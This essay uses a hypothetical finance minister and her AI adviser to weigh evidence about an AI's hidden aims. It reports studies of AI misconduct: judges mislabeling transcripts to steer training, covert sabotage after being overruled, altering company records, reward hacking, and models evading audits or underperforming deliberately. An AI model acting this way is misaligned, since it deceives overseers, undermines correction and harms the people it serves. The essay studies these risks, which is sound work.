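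The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied incentives on a much larger scale in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which covers over 600,000 runs of 23 models in 11 simulated environments. The researchers switched 12 features of the situation on and off at random and counted how often models did things their operators would not have approved. Six were "strategic", such as a threat to the model's continued operation, a conflict between its goals and its operators', or monitoring. The other six included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions to behave.

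Each group of features explained about half of the changes in behaviour. A conflict of goals multiplied the odds of misconduct by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 4% to about 6%. So models act to some extent as if they were pursuing goals against their operators, but they respond about as much to features that don't change anyone's incentives. UK AISI cautions that the even split depends on which features the researchers chose, and it leaves open why a conflict of goals matters. The model may be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict may only draw its attention to an opportunity.

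Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, ran a similar study with 400 scenarios and five models. Writing an explicit long-term goal into the scenario increased scheming more than any other factor. Pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to the model's replacement, often changed the model's reasoning but not its actions. Monitoring had mixed effects. Several models schemed more when told that someone was watching their actions but not their reasoning, so the minister can't assume that a visible audience always improves conduct. But Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, so their rates are a poor guide to how common scheming is.

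Scheming can be very rare when researchers don't supply the goal. Jannes Elstner summarises an experiment that varied stakes, oversight and the model's influence on the outcome in four realistic settings. Without special prompting, the scheming rate was close to zero, and the highest was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence and goal-seeking could raise the rate greatly, but prompts taken from real products rarely did.

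Two other papers measure the stakes differently. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared ratings of how much was at stake with how deceptive Llama-3.3-70B had been in several existing sets of tests. In two, deception increased with the stakes. In a third, the model was more likely to tell an auditor about a rule violation when the violation was larger. The researchers call the relationship "very unclear". *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) has two models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes the stakes without changing the best strategy, which isolates the effect of their size. However, the payoffs are only points in a game, and neither model is advising the other.

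*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks researchers want to test arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect a test when the stakes are high, so raising the stakes can also change who it thinks its audience is. This problem affects every study of this kind, and none of these experiments raises the stakes of bad advice from a bond auction to a country's reserves while keeping the model equally convinced that the situation is real.

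### Verdicts that depend on their consequences

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experimental parallel to a conditionally loyal adviser. The researchers gave models transcripts in which another AI system had refused its operator's instructions, and asked whether that system had complied. The correct answer was always no. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals out of future models. In another, they said developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose. In a third, they mentioned no consequence.

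| Judge | Wrong label when the truth would discourage refusals | Wrong label when the consequence is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 27.8% of calls when no consequence was stated. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same throughout, so difficulty can't explain the difference. Each figure is based on 90 calls. Testing Opus 4.8 only with the reversed consequence would have shown an error rate of about one in thirty and given no warning of the later results.

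Simple error explains little of this behaviour, and the sponsor's aim explains none of it. The models often stated their motive in their written reasoning. One judge wrote that the literal answer was "non-compliant" but that this label would teach future models not to refuse, so it returned the other label. These judges were pursuing a goal in the sense used earlier, because they chose their answers by the predicted results. They also broke Anthropic's published rules for Claude, which prohibit it from influencing training without authorisation, though the values they were defending may well have come from Anthropic's training.

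The motive was visible in the reasoning but not in the labels alone. The mislabeling was also fairly easy to reduce. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because it then declined to give a label. With the original definition and an explicit option to abstain, Mythos Preview's rate was 4.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave wrong labels in 26.7% of calls. Models from other companies erred far less in the basic version, between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time. But the researchers had picked transcripts about distress in AI systems and mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models tend to take a stand, so these results don't show that the other models would label accurately on subjects where they tend to take a stand themselves.

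Lynch and colleagues also found open and covert sabotage. In a simulated research project, the project lead overruled Gemini 3.1 Pro's objection to an experiment. Gemini then interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never sabotaged the experiment covertly. Gemini did so in seven of the 12 runs where it said it suspected a test and in four of the eight where it did not. The blackmail study found the opposite pattern, but 20 runs are too few to conclude much from this difference.

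In a third scenario, the founder of a failing company tried to hide a payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 altered or created company records to help him in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it used his laptop to warn the investors. A single fixed aim would not easily explain both actions. The model's behavior seems to have depended on small differences in how each conversation unfolded.

### Evidence of patience

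Sobel's enemy gives up small gains to win a large one later. To show that a model does this, an experimenter would have to see it decline small chances to advance some aim, see it take a large one, and rule out simpler reasons for the difference. These studies show that a model can act badly under certain contrived conditions, but not that it has been waiting for them. Gemini's two months on the research project, for example, were a backstory in its system prompt, so it had not spent them earning anyone's trust.

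Games between models suggest less calculated behaviour. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025), all four models tested chose deception over confession every time in one game, without being prompted to deceive. But *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that most models broke public promises by picking the option with the higher payoff, with no sign in their reasoning that they had noticed. The researchers could judge only the reasoning that the models wrote down. A larger audience made little difference, as overall lying rates differed by less than 3.3 percentage points between groups of three and five.

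Santos-Grueiro's imaginary agent that relied on guardrails wasn't deceiving anyone, and it has a real counterpart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

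The minister can't replace her 5% doubt with any of these rates. The high ones come from scenarios that researchers built or searched for because they produced misconduct, and the near-zero ones come from settings that may have contained nothing to prompt it. But Opus 4.8 gave false labels in 74.4% of calls under one stated consequence and 3.3% under the other, so she would be wrong to cut her doubt to almost nothing on the grounds that honesty that depends on the circumstances is only a theoretical possibility.

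## What evidence could there be about an adviser's aims?

The minister started out thinking there was a 5% chance that her adviser was only conditionally loyal, and she should defer over the reserves only if that chance falls below about 1%. That would take evidence at least 5.3 times as likely to come from a loyal adviser as from a conditionally loyal one. Another good auction recommendation is equally likely to come from either, so she needs evidence other than the adviser's track record.

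### Goldman's five sources

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about a subject she can't judge herself. He lists five sources of evidence, and most of them bear on competence:

| Source of evidence | What it mainly bears on | When it would expose a conditionally loyal adviser |
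|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Competence, or the answer itself | If the layperson can check the whole argument |
| Agreement from other experts | Competence | If the other experts don't share the adviser's aims |
| Ratings and credentials | Competence | If the raters also tested for aims |
| Interests and biases | Aims | If she can find out what they are |
| Track record | Competence | If past stakes were high enough |

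Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of the five sources of evidence. A layperson can check it because many claims that only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to assess later. Few people can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will be able to see whether it happens. The adviser's forecast about the currency will become just as easy to check, but too late to help the minister.

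Only one item on Goldman's list is directly about aims. He says that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the layperson should trust the other more. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The researchers may not have lied, since an interest can also distort a sincere opinion.

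Goldman adds that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a layperson to discover. With an AI adviser, they are closer to being among the harder things. The minister has a full record of its advice but very little idea of what, if anything, it wants.

### Advice that costs the adviser something

When a drug company pays for a study and the researchers conclude that its drug works badly, the money can't explain their conclusion. Similarly, advice that hurts the adviser is evidence of loyalty if a disloyal adviser would have been unlikely to give it.

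A surgeon who advises against an operation gives up a fee, and his patient knows it. The minister doesn't know her adviser's aims, so she can't tell which of its recommendations go against them. But she can test a particular suspicion. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that it favours whatever gets its contract renewed, she can ask it whether a rival product would serve the ministry better. Suppose that a rival really is better, that a loyal adviser would always admit this, and that an adviser seeking renewal would admit it one time in ten. If her adviser admits it, the chance that it is seeking renewal falls to about 0.5%.

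That figure covers only one possible aim. Recommending its own replacement would also work against many others, because an adviser usually has to be in its post to exploit a crisis. But a patient adviser might expect the minister to be so impressed by its candour that she kept it, and so lose nothing by giving that answer. An adviser that wanted the country to abandon its currency might also be willing to give way to a newer version with the same aim. The test is therefore most informative if the adviser knows that the minister will act on its answer, and if the replacement would come from somewhere else.

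### Reasons the minister can check

If the minister can verify every premise of an argument and see that the conclusion follows, the adviser's aims no longer matter. Goldman calls this *direct* justification, and thinks laypeople struggle to get it from experts because they usually can't assess many of the premises, or how strongly those premises support the conclusion.

He also describes an *indirect* kind. Suppose one expert can answer every objection her rival raises, but the rival can't answer hers. A layperson who can't follow the details may still infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because debaters and well-coached witnesses can learn to give them. But even an expert who deserves to win the debate has shown only competence, which a conditionally loyal adviser also has.

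An argument can mislead even if every premise in it is true. Suppose the adviser supports its recommendation with six examples of central banks that successfully defended their currencies. The minister's staff confirm all six in an hour, but they don't notice that the adviser has left out nine banks that failed. Similarly, the flight-booking models described earlier made no false statements about prices, but they often didn't mention the sponsorship. A second adviser assigned to find omissions would help.

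The minister could also ask for reasons she can soon check. If the forecast implies that sales of the currency will halve by Thursday, she can hold back most of the reserves until then. A wrong prediction would count against the forecast, but a correct one would be weaker evidence than it seems, because an adviser that wanted the reserves spent could be honest about Thursday and lie about the following week.

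### Advisers with different origins

Suppose the minister consults a second AI adviser and it agrees with the first. Goldman uses probability theory to work out when such agreement is worth anything. Let *H* be the claim that the defence will succeed, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and second adviser endorsing it. Together, the two endorsements multiply the odds of *H* by

[P(*X* | *H*) ÷ P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) ÷ P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

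The second bracket is the second adviser's contribution. It equals 1, and so adds nothing, if the second adviser is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them agreeing with him is no better evidence than his opinion alone.

Goldman's calculation concerns opinions that experts take from one another, but shared aims do similar damage. Consider advisers that are right 90% of the time when they are honest, each with a one in ten chance of wanting the reserves spent whatever the facts. Suppose that success and failure were equally likely beforehand, that honest advisers make mistakes independently, and that every adviser the minister asks recommends the defence:

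| Number of advisers | Chance of success if their aims arose separately | Chance of success if all of them have the hidden aim or none does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 96% | 88% |
| 3 | 99% | 88% |

In the right-hand column, a third adviser adds nothing, because almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the advisers share an aim. Asking a hundred would be even worse, because honest advisers with these error rates would almost never all agree, so unanimity would suggest a common aim. The minister would do better to ask the governor of her central bank. If he is honest, makes mistakes independently of the first adviser, and is right only 70% of the time, his agreement would still raise the chance of success to 92%.

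AI advisers might share aims because they are copies of one system, or because their developers used similar training material and rewarded similar answers. Goldman says that a second expert's agreement carries extra weight if she has her own evidence, or if she has looked for faults in the first expert's reasons and found none. The minister could check whether her second adviser has ever corrected the first. A record of corrections would be good evidence that the advisers make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they have different aims. Some of the models described in the previous section gave false verdicts to protect another system's tendency to refuse instructions, though nobody had asked them to protect it.

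### What the developers know about its training

The adviser's developers know what they rewarded in training. If they rewarded recommendations that ministers liked, the minister should expect flattery. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about how to catch AI systems with the wrong aims, reports that the problems found so far have generally come from understandable mistakes in training. For example, tests of partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 found *reward hacking* on programming tasks, meaning the model earned high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Changes to the training partly fixed this.

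The essay also concedes that developers are unlikely in the short term to understand training well enough to predict reliably whether a given attempt will produce the aims they want. One difficulty is that several aims can fit the same rewards, as they did for the agent that learned to run to the right when its developers wanted it to collect a coin.

A model can also pick up behaviour that nobody rewarded. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI system had behaved in a certain way. The documents described the behaviour without demonstrating it, but a model told that it was this system behaved as they described. A minister who asked only what the developers had rewarded would not have found out about this behaviour.

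### Audits for hidden aims

A conditionally loyal adviser must differ internally from a loyal one, because something in it has to respond to the stakes. An auditor might be able to find this difference before a crisis. Researchers can test auditors by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking the auditors to find it.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then gave the model to teams who didn't know what the objective was. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *Putting up Bumpers* says that several independent methods could reveal facts about the model that ordinary behavioural tests would not readily show. One method breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable features, and another prompts the model to write as someone other than the assistant. The essay describes the circumstances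 of the exercise as relatively favourable. In a different exercise, auditors who could only question models from the outside failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of tests. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods of instilling each behaviour and two of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The auditor, an AI system called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

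The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write a wide range of text openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining or altering the target's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models with the more effective training against confession. One of these tools, which pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults.

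One of the hidden behaviours closely resembles conditional loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered this, and the tools for looking inside the model didn't help. But when the auditor made the model write the user's side of many conversations, it invented users from Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

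An auditor could try the same method on the minister's adviser. If the adviser kept generating users who were ministers in the middle of currency crises, the auditor would have good reason to examine how it treats them. But the method exposed the model because it reproduced the kind of user in its training data. An adviser that had become conditionally loyal without any training on crises would have no such examples to reproduce.

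If a loyal adviser always passes an audit, the audit has to catch at least 81% of conditionally loyal advisers to bring the minister's doubt below 1%. The best tool exceeded that figure on models trained with documents, but it did far worse on the others. On the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Even the high figures may overstate how well the method works. Every model in the study had something to hide, so the results don't show how often the auditor would accuse an innocent model. A minister who received ten guesses about her adviser wouldn't know whether any of them was right.

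Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that aims planted by narrow training may be easier to find than aims that develop more diffusely, but they suggest more capable auditors may make better use of the same tools.

### Combining several checks

*Putting up Bumpers* proposes using about half a dozen largely independent checks, because no single one is reliable enough. If each of six checks catches 40% of disloyal advisers, and the checks fail independently, only about 5% of disloyal advisers will pass them all. If the minister initially sees a 5% chance that her adviser is disloyal, that chance falls to about 0.25% once it passes all six. But if one disloyal adviser in five can evade every check, for instance because it recognises when someone is testing it, the chance falls only to about 1.2%.

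The essay's procedure is to audit a model, return to an earlier stage of training if the audit finds a problem, and try again. Anthropic acknowledges that repeating this many times may select for models that can evade the audits. Suppose the checks catch 90% of disloyal advisers and pass every loyal one. If half of all training attempts produce a loyal adviser, about 9% of the advisers that pass are disloyal. If only one attempt in ten does, about 47% of those that pass are disloyal. The minister should therefore ask how many versions failed before hers passed.

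Anthropic intended the approach for systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. It expects the approach to be less reliable for systems that reason much better than people, since they might get around the checks in ways no human tester had thought of.

### Rules that make motives matter less

The law has long dealt with advisers whose motives nobody can see. In English law, trustees, solicitors and company directors are *fiduciaries*, who must act in the interests of the people they serve. The *no-conflict rule* forbids them to put themselves in a position where their own interests may conflict with that duty, unless they have informed consent.

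In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market on behalf of a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him give up the lease and the profits, although it didn't accuse him of fraud and the child couldn't have got the lease anyway. If trustees could keep such leases, it would be hard to tell which of them had really tried to renew for the beneficiary.

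Legislators could impose a similar duty on companies that supply AI advisers, perhaps forbidding them to take commissions or any payment that depends on which policy the minister chooses. This would deal with sponsors' aims without requiring the minister to prove that a sponsor had influenced a particular recommendation. But a company can't end a conflict of interest it doesn't know about, so the rule wouldn't remove an aim that the adviser had picked up by accident in training. Imposing the duty on the adviser itself would achieve even less, because a court can take a trustee's profits, but an adviser that wanted the currency to collapse would have none.

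Liability would give the company a reason to look for such accidents, just as a promise to cover the minister's losses would. If the law made the company pay whether or not anyone was at fault, the minister also wouldn't have to prove that the advice was more than an honest mistake. But liability may create a new conflict of interest, because a company that fears lawsuits could train its adviser to recommend whatever is easiest to defend in court, much as some doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves.

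### When disclosure makes advice worse

A milder rule allows conflicts of interest but requires advisers to disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. A minister who learned that her adviser's developer had a stake in her decision could discount the advice accordingly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can go wrong because people don't discount the advice enough and because disclosure can make the advice more biased.

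Cain describes the experiment in his doctoral dissertation. He and his colleagues recruited 147 students and made each one an adviser or an estimator. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers examined the jars closely and suggested values. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, estimators received the advice with a note about this conflict under it in large bold type.

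| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Difference from the true average of $18.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | −$1.68 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | +$2.00 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | +$6.00 |

Disclosure therefore raised the average suggestion by $4, so an estimator had to discount it by that much more to be no worse off than before. Cain offers two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) develops both explanations in further experiments and concludes that disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Carnegie Mellon University reports that disclosure also led advisers to give higher figures in another study, in which 97 pairs of participants estimated the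 number of dots on a grid.

In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect, when their clients could punish them, or when professional norms were strong. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review these studies and argue that they made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a very narrow range, so the feedback often exposed advice outside that range as a deliberate lie. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection seems fair. It also applies to the minister, who couldn't tell a biased forecast from an honest mistake even after losing the reserves.

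Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a study of advisers with reputations at stake, suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients. However, competition can only discourage bad advice that clients eventually recognise.

An AI adviser may not feel guilt, in which case Cain's second explanation wouldn't apply. The first would apply to any adviser that chooses its words for their expected effect. If an AI adviser wanted the reserves spent and expected the minister to discount its stated confidence, it could claim to be 95% sure when it was 80% sure. Disclosure would still be useful if it led the company to avoid the conflict of interest, because the minister would then have no conflict to correct for.

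### Evidence at three levels

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, bring many of these sources of evidence together. They work for Google and Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants. They argue that users need to consider both competence and *alignment*, which here means whether an assistant and its developer share the user's values and interests. To judge both, they say, users need evidence at three levels:

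- **Assistant design:** the developer tests the assistant before and after release, studies how it affects users, and invests in research on alignment and on interpreting its internal workings.
- **Organisational practices:** the developer publishes claims that outsiders can test, and its internal testers work independently of the people who build the assistant.
- **Third-party governance:** regulators, outside auditors and professional bodies check the developer's work and give users a way to seek redress.

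Manzini and colleagues think each level makes up for weaknesses in the one before. Developers can't foresee every use of an assistant, so good design isn't enough without good practices. But commercial pressure can undermine a company's practices, so outsiders have to check them. At this third level, it can be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, because one company may build the underlying model and another the assistant.

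For the minister, an outside audit of the adviser itself would be better evidence than a published ethics charter, because a company could honestly follow its charter and still sell an adviser with a hidden aim. Manzini and colleagues accept that a developer's documents can signal trustworthiness but not fully prove it.

### Trust or assured reliance?

Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust from *confidence*, or "assured reliance", a term they take from earlier philosophical work. A patient may know nothing about her surgeon's motives and still be confident in him because of the laws and professional standards he works under. On this view, people need to trust less when they have more evidence, and they should look for assurances rather than rely on trust when the other party may have competing interests.

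Fiduciary rules and liability offer the minister this kind of assurance. They make disloyalty less profitable, at least for the company, but they don't show what the adviser's disposition is. Like the dutiful wife in Baier's example, an adviser that behaves well because of its circumstances may stop when they change. Audits and costly advice are evidence about the disposition itself. Strong enough evidence of this kind could establish robust willingness, and someone who thinks AI can be trustworthy could then reasonably say the minister trusts her adviser. Ryan would say she has better grounds for relying on it. On both views, she would have more reason to expect good advice where the rules had no force.

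### Who audits the auditors?

The minister can't carry out an audit herself, so she has to rely on an auditor, who may also be incompetent or disloyal. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post, argues more generally that asking other experts doesn't solve the problem, because one still needs a way to judge them. If every auditor needs another auditor, the minister never reaches a conclusion.

To judge competence, Goldman starts from a few experts whose success laypeople can see for themselves, then extends some credit to the people those experts train or recommend. Auditors can also build a record of success that laypeople can see. The minister's staff could ask a laboratory to plant a hidden aim in some copies of a model and leave others alone, keep the list in a sealed envelope, and see whether the auditor can tell the copies apart. The staff could count the correct answers without understanding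 the auditor's methods. The copies without a hidden aim would also show how often the auditor raises false alarms. However, the test would cover only the kinds of aim that somebody had thought of planting.

The auditor's own loyalty is harder to test, but the minister doesn't need to be certain of it, because a corrupt auditor harms her only if the adviser is also disloyal. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the adviser is disloyal and, independently, a 5% chance that the auditor is corrupt and would approve any adviser. Suppose also that an honest auditor would catch 90% of disloyal advisers and never accuse a loyal one. An approval then lowers her doubt about the adviser from 5% to about 0.8%. If she were certain that the auditor was honest, it would lower her doubt to about 0.5%. A second auditor to check the first could therefore reduce her doubt only slightly further.

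This reasoning fails if the two risks are connected. A company that suspected a problem with its adviser would have a reason to look for a lenient auditor. If that search succeeded half the time, an approval would lower the minister's doubt only to about 2.8%. She can reduce this risk by choosing and paying the auditor herself. She also knows more about what tempts human auditors than about what might tempt an AI adviser, so she can reasonably rely on auditors with professional reputations and no stake in the company without having them checked in turn.

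## Can it be rational to defer to an adviser one does not trust?

A currency crisis may not leave time for an audit. Suppose the minister has to decide tonight, still has a 5% doubt about the adviser's loyalty, and can't learn anything in time to reduce it. She doesn't trust the adviser, but she could still follow its recommendation, as Sam relied on a partner he had serious doubts about. Whether that would be reasonable depends partly on what she would do instead.

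### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, distinguishes two things that people can hand over to AI systems. They hand over *trust* when they put a system in a position to harm them badly if it chose to. They hand over *decisions* when the system decides for them, either openly or because the person who formally approves each decision does whatever the system recommends.

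Kokotajlo's small-scale examples come from programming. Someone who lets an AI system write most of his code has handed over trust if the system could have hidden security flaws in it without his noticing, and decisions if he states a goal and then accepts every suggestion that doesn't look absurd within two seconds. The minister could hand over trust without handing over decisions. If the adviser wrote the software that pays out the reserves, it might be able to steal them even if she never asked for its opinion. Kokotajlo finds the reverse harder to imagine on a large scale, because the AI would have to make every important decision while other systems and people watched it closely enough to prevent serious harm.

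Kokotajlo tests whether a ruler has handed over decisions by asking whose mind an outsider would study to predict them. A child king's word may be law, but if he lets his grand vizier run the kingdom, anyone who wants to know whether it will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. By this test, a minister who signs a recommendation she can't check has handed over the decision.

Kokotajlo's sense of "trust" is weaker than Baier's, because someone can hand over trust in this sense while fearing harm, as Baier's customers do when they keep buying from the shop with the poisoned food.

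### An honest chief executive with different values

Kokotajlo compares handing over decisions with choosing a charity's chief executive. Some candidates might lie to the board or make themselves impossible to dismiss. The board might still be wrong to hire a candidate who would never do either and would obey every order, because her values or attitude to risk could take the charity in a direction the board never wanted.

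An adviser like this would never betray the minister, but it could still give her the wrong advice. Suppose devaluing the currency would certainly cost the country 200, while defending it carries a 15% chance of losing 1,000. An adviser that cares only about the average loss will recommend the defence, which costs 150 on average. A minister who wants to rule out the larger loss might prefer to devalue. If she asks how it weighed the risk, an honest adviser will tell her and she can choose for herself. But a long analysis contains many such judgements, and she won't know to ask about all of them.

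A principal can accept a larger difference in values when she hands over less. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove that being willing to hand over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Roughly, once the principal learned what the agent believes and wants, she would have to agree with its preference between any two actions. Handing over only one kind of decision requires much less alignment. For example, people sensibly use financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay.

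In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box, but he values opening it either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. If he shared her values, she would get about 2.33 on average by letting him decide. With his bias she gets about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. But if the bias were only half a point either way, he would make the same choices as someone who shared her values, and she would still get about 2.33.

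### Objections to the distinction

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, a reader called Onni objected that both kinds of handover are "slippery". Kokotajlo suggests that people might avoid handing over trust by having AI systems watch one another, but he also says that this hands over trust to the AIs collectively, since they could still do harm if they all colluded. Onni pointed out that a company's employees could also destroy it if they all decided to, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed over trust. Onni would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether one AI or several competing ones hold power.

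Kokotajlo had already said that both kinds of handover are matters of degree, and he replied that the comparison with employees left him somewhat dissatisfied with his terms. The minister doesn't need a sharp line. It is more useful for her to ask how much harm the adviser could do her before anyone noticed, and who else would have to fail for that to happen.

Another reader described a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI system's briefings and analyses, and thought this started to feel like "decision handoff in disguise". The minister is often in this position. Even if she rejects the recommendation to spend the reserves, her reasons will include what she thinks would happen otherwise. If that forecast came from the adviser, the adviser's judgement has shaped her refusal. The adviser may also have left out an option, such as a loan from another central bank,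 that she would have preferred to all those it listed.

### Greenblatt on work that nobody can check

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Stastny consider a much larger handover, in which an AI company would let its systems do virtually all the work of developing safer successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Much of that work is like the reserves decision, because nobody can effectively check it.

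Greenblatt requires these systems to be wise and competent as well as free of hostile aims. Wisdom includes forming sound judgements where feedback on results is poor or missing. The systems must be good at confusing, open-ended work and really try to do it well, even though it is far from anything their developers could have checked in training. They must also let people correct them or shut them down. As a rough standard, he suggests the situation should be as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers were doing the work. He hopes the systems needn't be perfect at first, because good enough ones would improve their own alignment and judgement and those of their successors, but he admits it is unclear how easy it would be to build systems that good.

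He proposes to test for this partly by having developers train one version of a system with careful checking and another with weak checking, then compare the two on harder tasks that experts can still assess with enough effort. If the weakly checked version does nearly as well, that is some reason to expect good work on tasks that nobody can assess. A ministry could use the same method to find out whether an adviser had merely learned to please its checkers, but the method would not expose an adviser that was waiting for a currency crisis, because both versions would do well.

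Greenblatt acknowledges this gap. For most of the post, he assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming and anything else that would make tests very misleading, such as evaluation awareness. He estimates that ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in becoming, say, 95% sure that deference will go well. A minister who made the same assumption would start by setting her 5% doubt to zero. She can therefore use his account to decide what else to look for in a loyal adviser, but it assumes loyalty, which her adviser's record can't establish.

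Deference can also be partial. Developers might defer on some tasks and keep control of others, or accept a system's final answer while restricting what it can do to produce it. If the systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people could keep making strategic choices until later systems were ready. The minister could likewise defer on auctions and make the reserves decision herself. However, Greenblatt doubts that deference would be much less demanding if people kept only the highest-level decisions and still took the AI's advice on them. This fits the worry about the president and his briefings.

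### When the alternatives are worse

Kokotajlo's rule, which he calls a first approximation, is to hand over trust only to AI systems that are trustworthy. A commenter, evidently Greenblatt because they refer to the deference post as their own, disagreed. The commenter wrote that it could well be a good idea to hand over trust while there is "a serious chance" that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. The reply, evidently from Kokotajlo, was that people shouldn't come to see this as reasonable just because it will probably happen. He added that the two didn't disagree much in substance, since his post had also allowed for worse alternatives, giving the example of an arms race on the brink of a world war.

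The arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose that loyal advice would always save the reserves, disloyal advice would always lose them, and the minister would lose them with probability *a* if she decided alone. She should then defer whenever she puts the probability that the adviser is disloyal below *a*. The threshold of about 1% used so far applies to a minister who would almost certainly save the reserves without advice. If she would lose them 60% of the time on her own, deferring to an adviser she thinks is 5% likely to be disloyal cuts the risk to 5%.

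She should defer even to an adviser that is probably disloyal, as long as her chance of failing without it is higher than the chance that it is disloyal. Greenblatt also accepts this, and says it could make sense to defer to AIs that are likely scheming, as a "hail mary", if there is little enough time. Herrmann and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which Bob is trying to make Alice as badly off as possible, but even the worst of his options is better for her than the best of her own.

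So it can be rational to defer to an adviser one doesn't trust. Kokotajlo's worry about what people come to see as reasonable still applies, because *a* depends partly on earlier choices. A ministry that dismissed its currency experts last year has a worse alternative to the adviser this year, so it can reasonably accept more doubt about the adviser, even though the adviser has not become more loyal.

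### Who says that the alternatives are worse?

The minister needs an estimate of *a*, and an adviser that wanted the reserves spent would give her a high one. Suppose her adviser warns her that she has a 60% chance of losing the reserves if she decides alone. She had thought that only one crisis in twenty was this bad, and that in the rest her chance of losing them was 1%. Suppose also that a loyal adviser would give this warning only when it was true, and a disloyal one would always give it.

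If she takes the warning at face value, she compares a 60% risk from deciding alone with a 5% risk from deferring, and she defers. But of every 1,000 such advisers, all 50 disloyal ones give the warning, along with about 48 of the 950 loyal ones. Hearing it should therefore raise her probability that the adviser is disloyal from 5% to about 51%. Her risk from deciding alone rises only to about 31%, because the warning may well be false, so she should refuse to defer.

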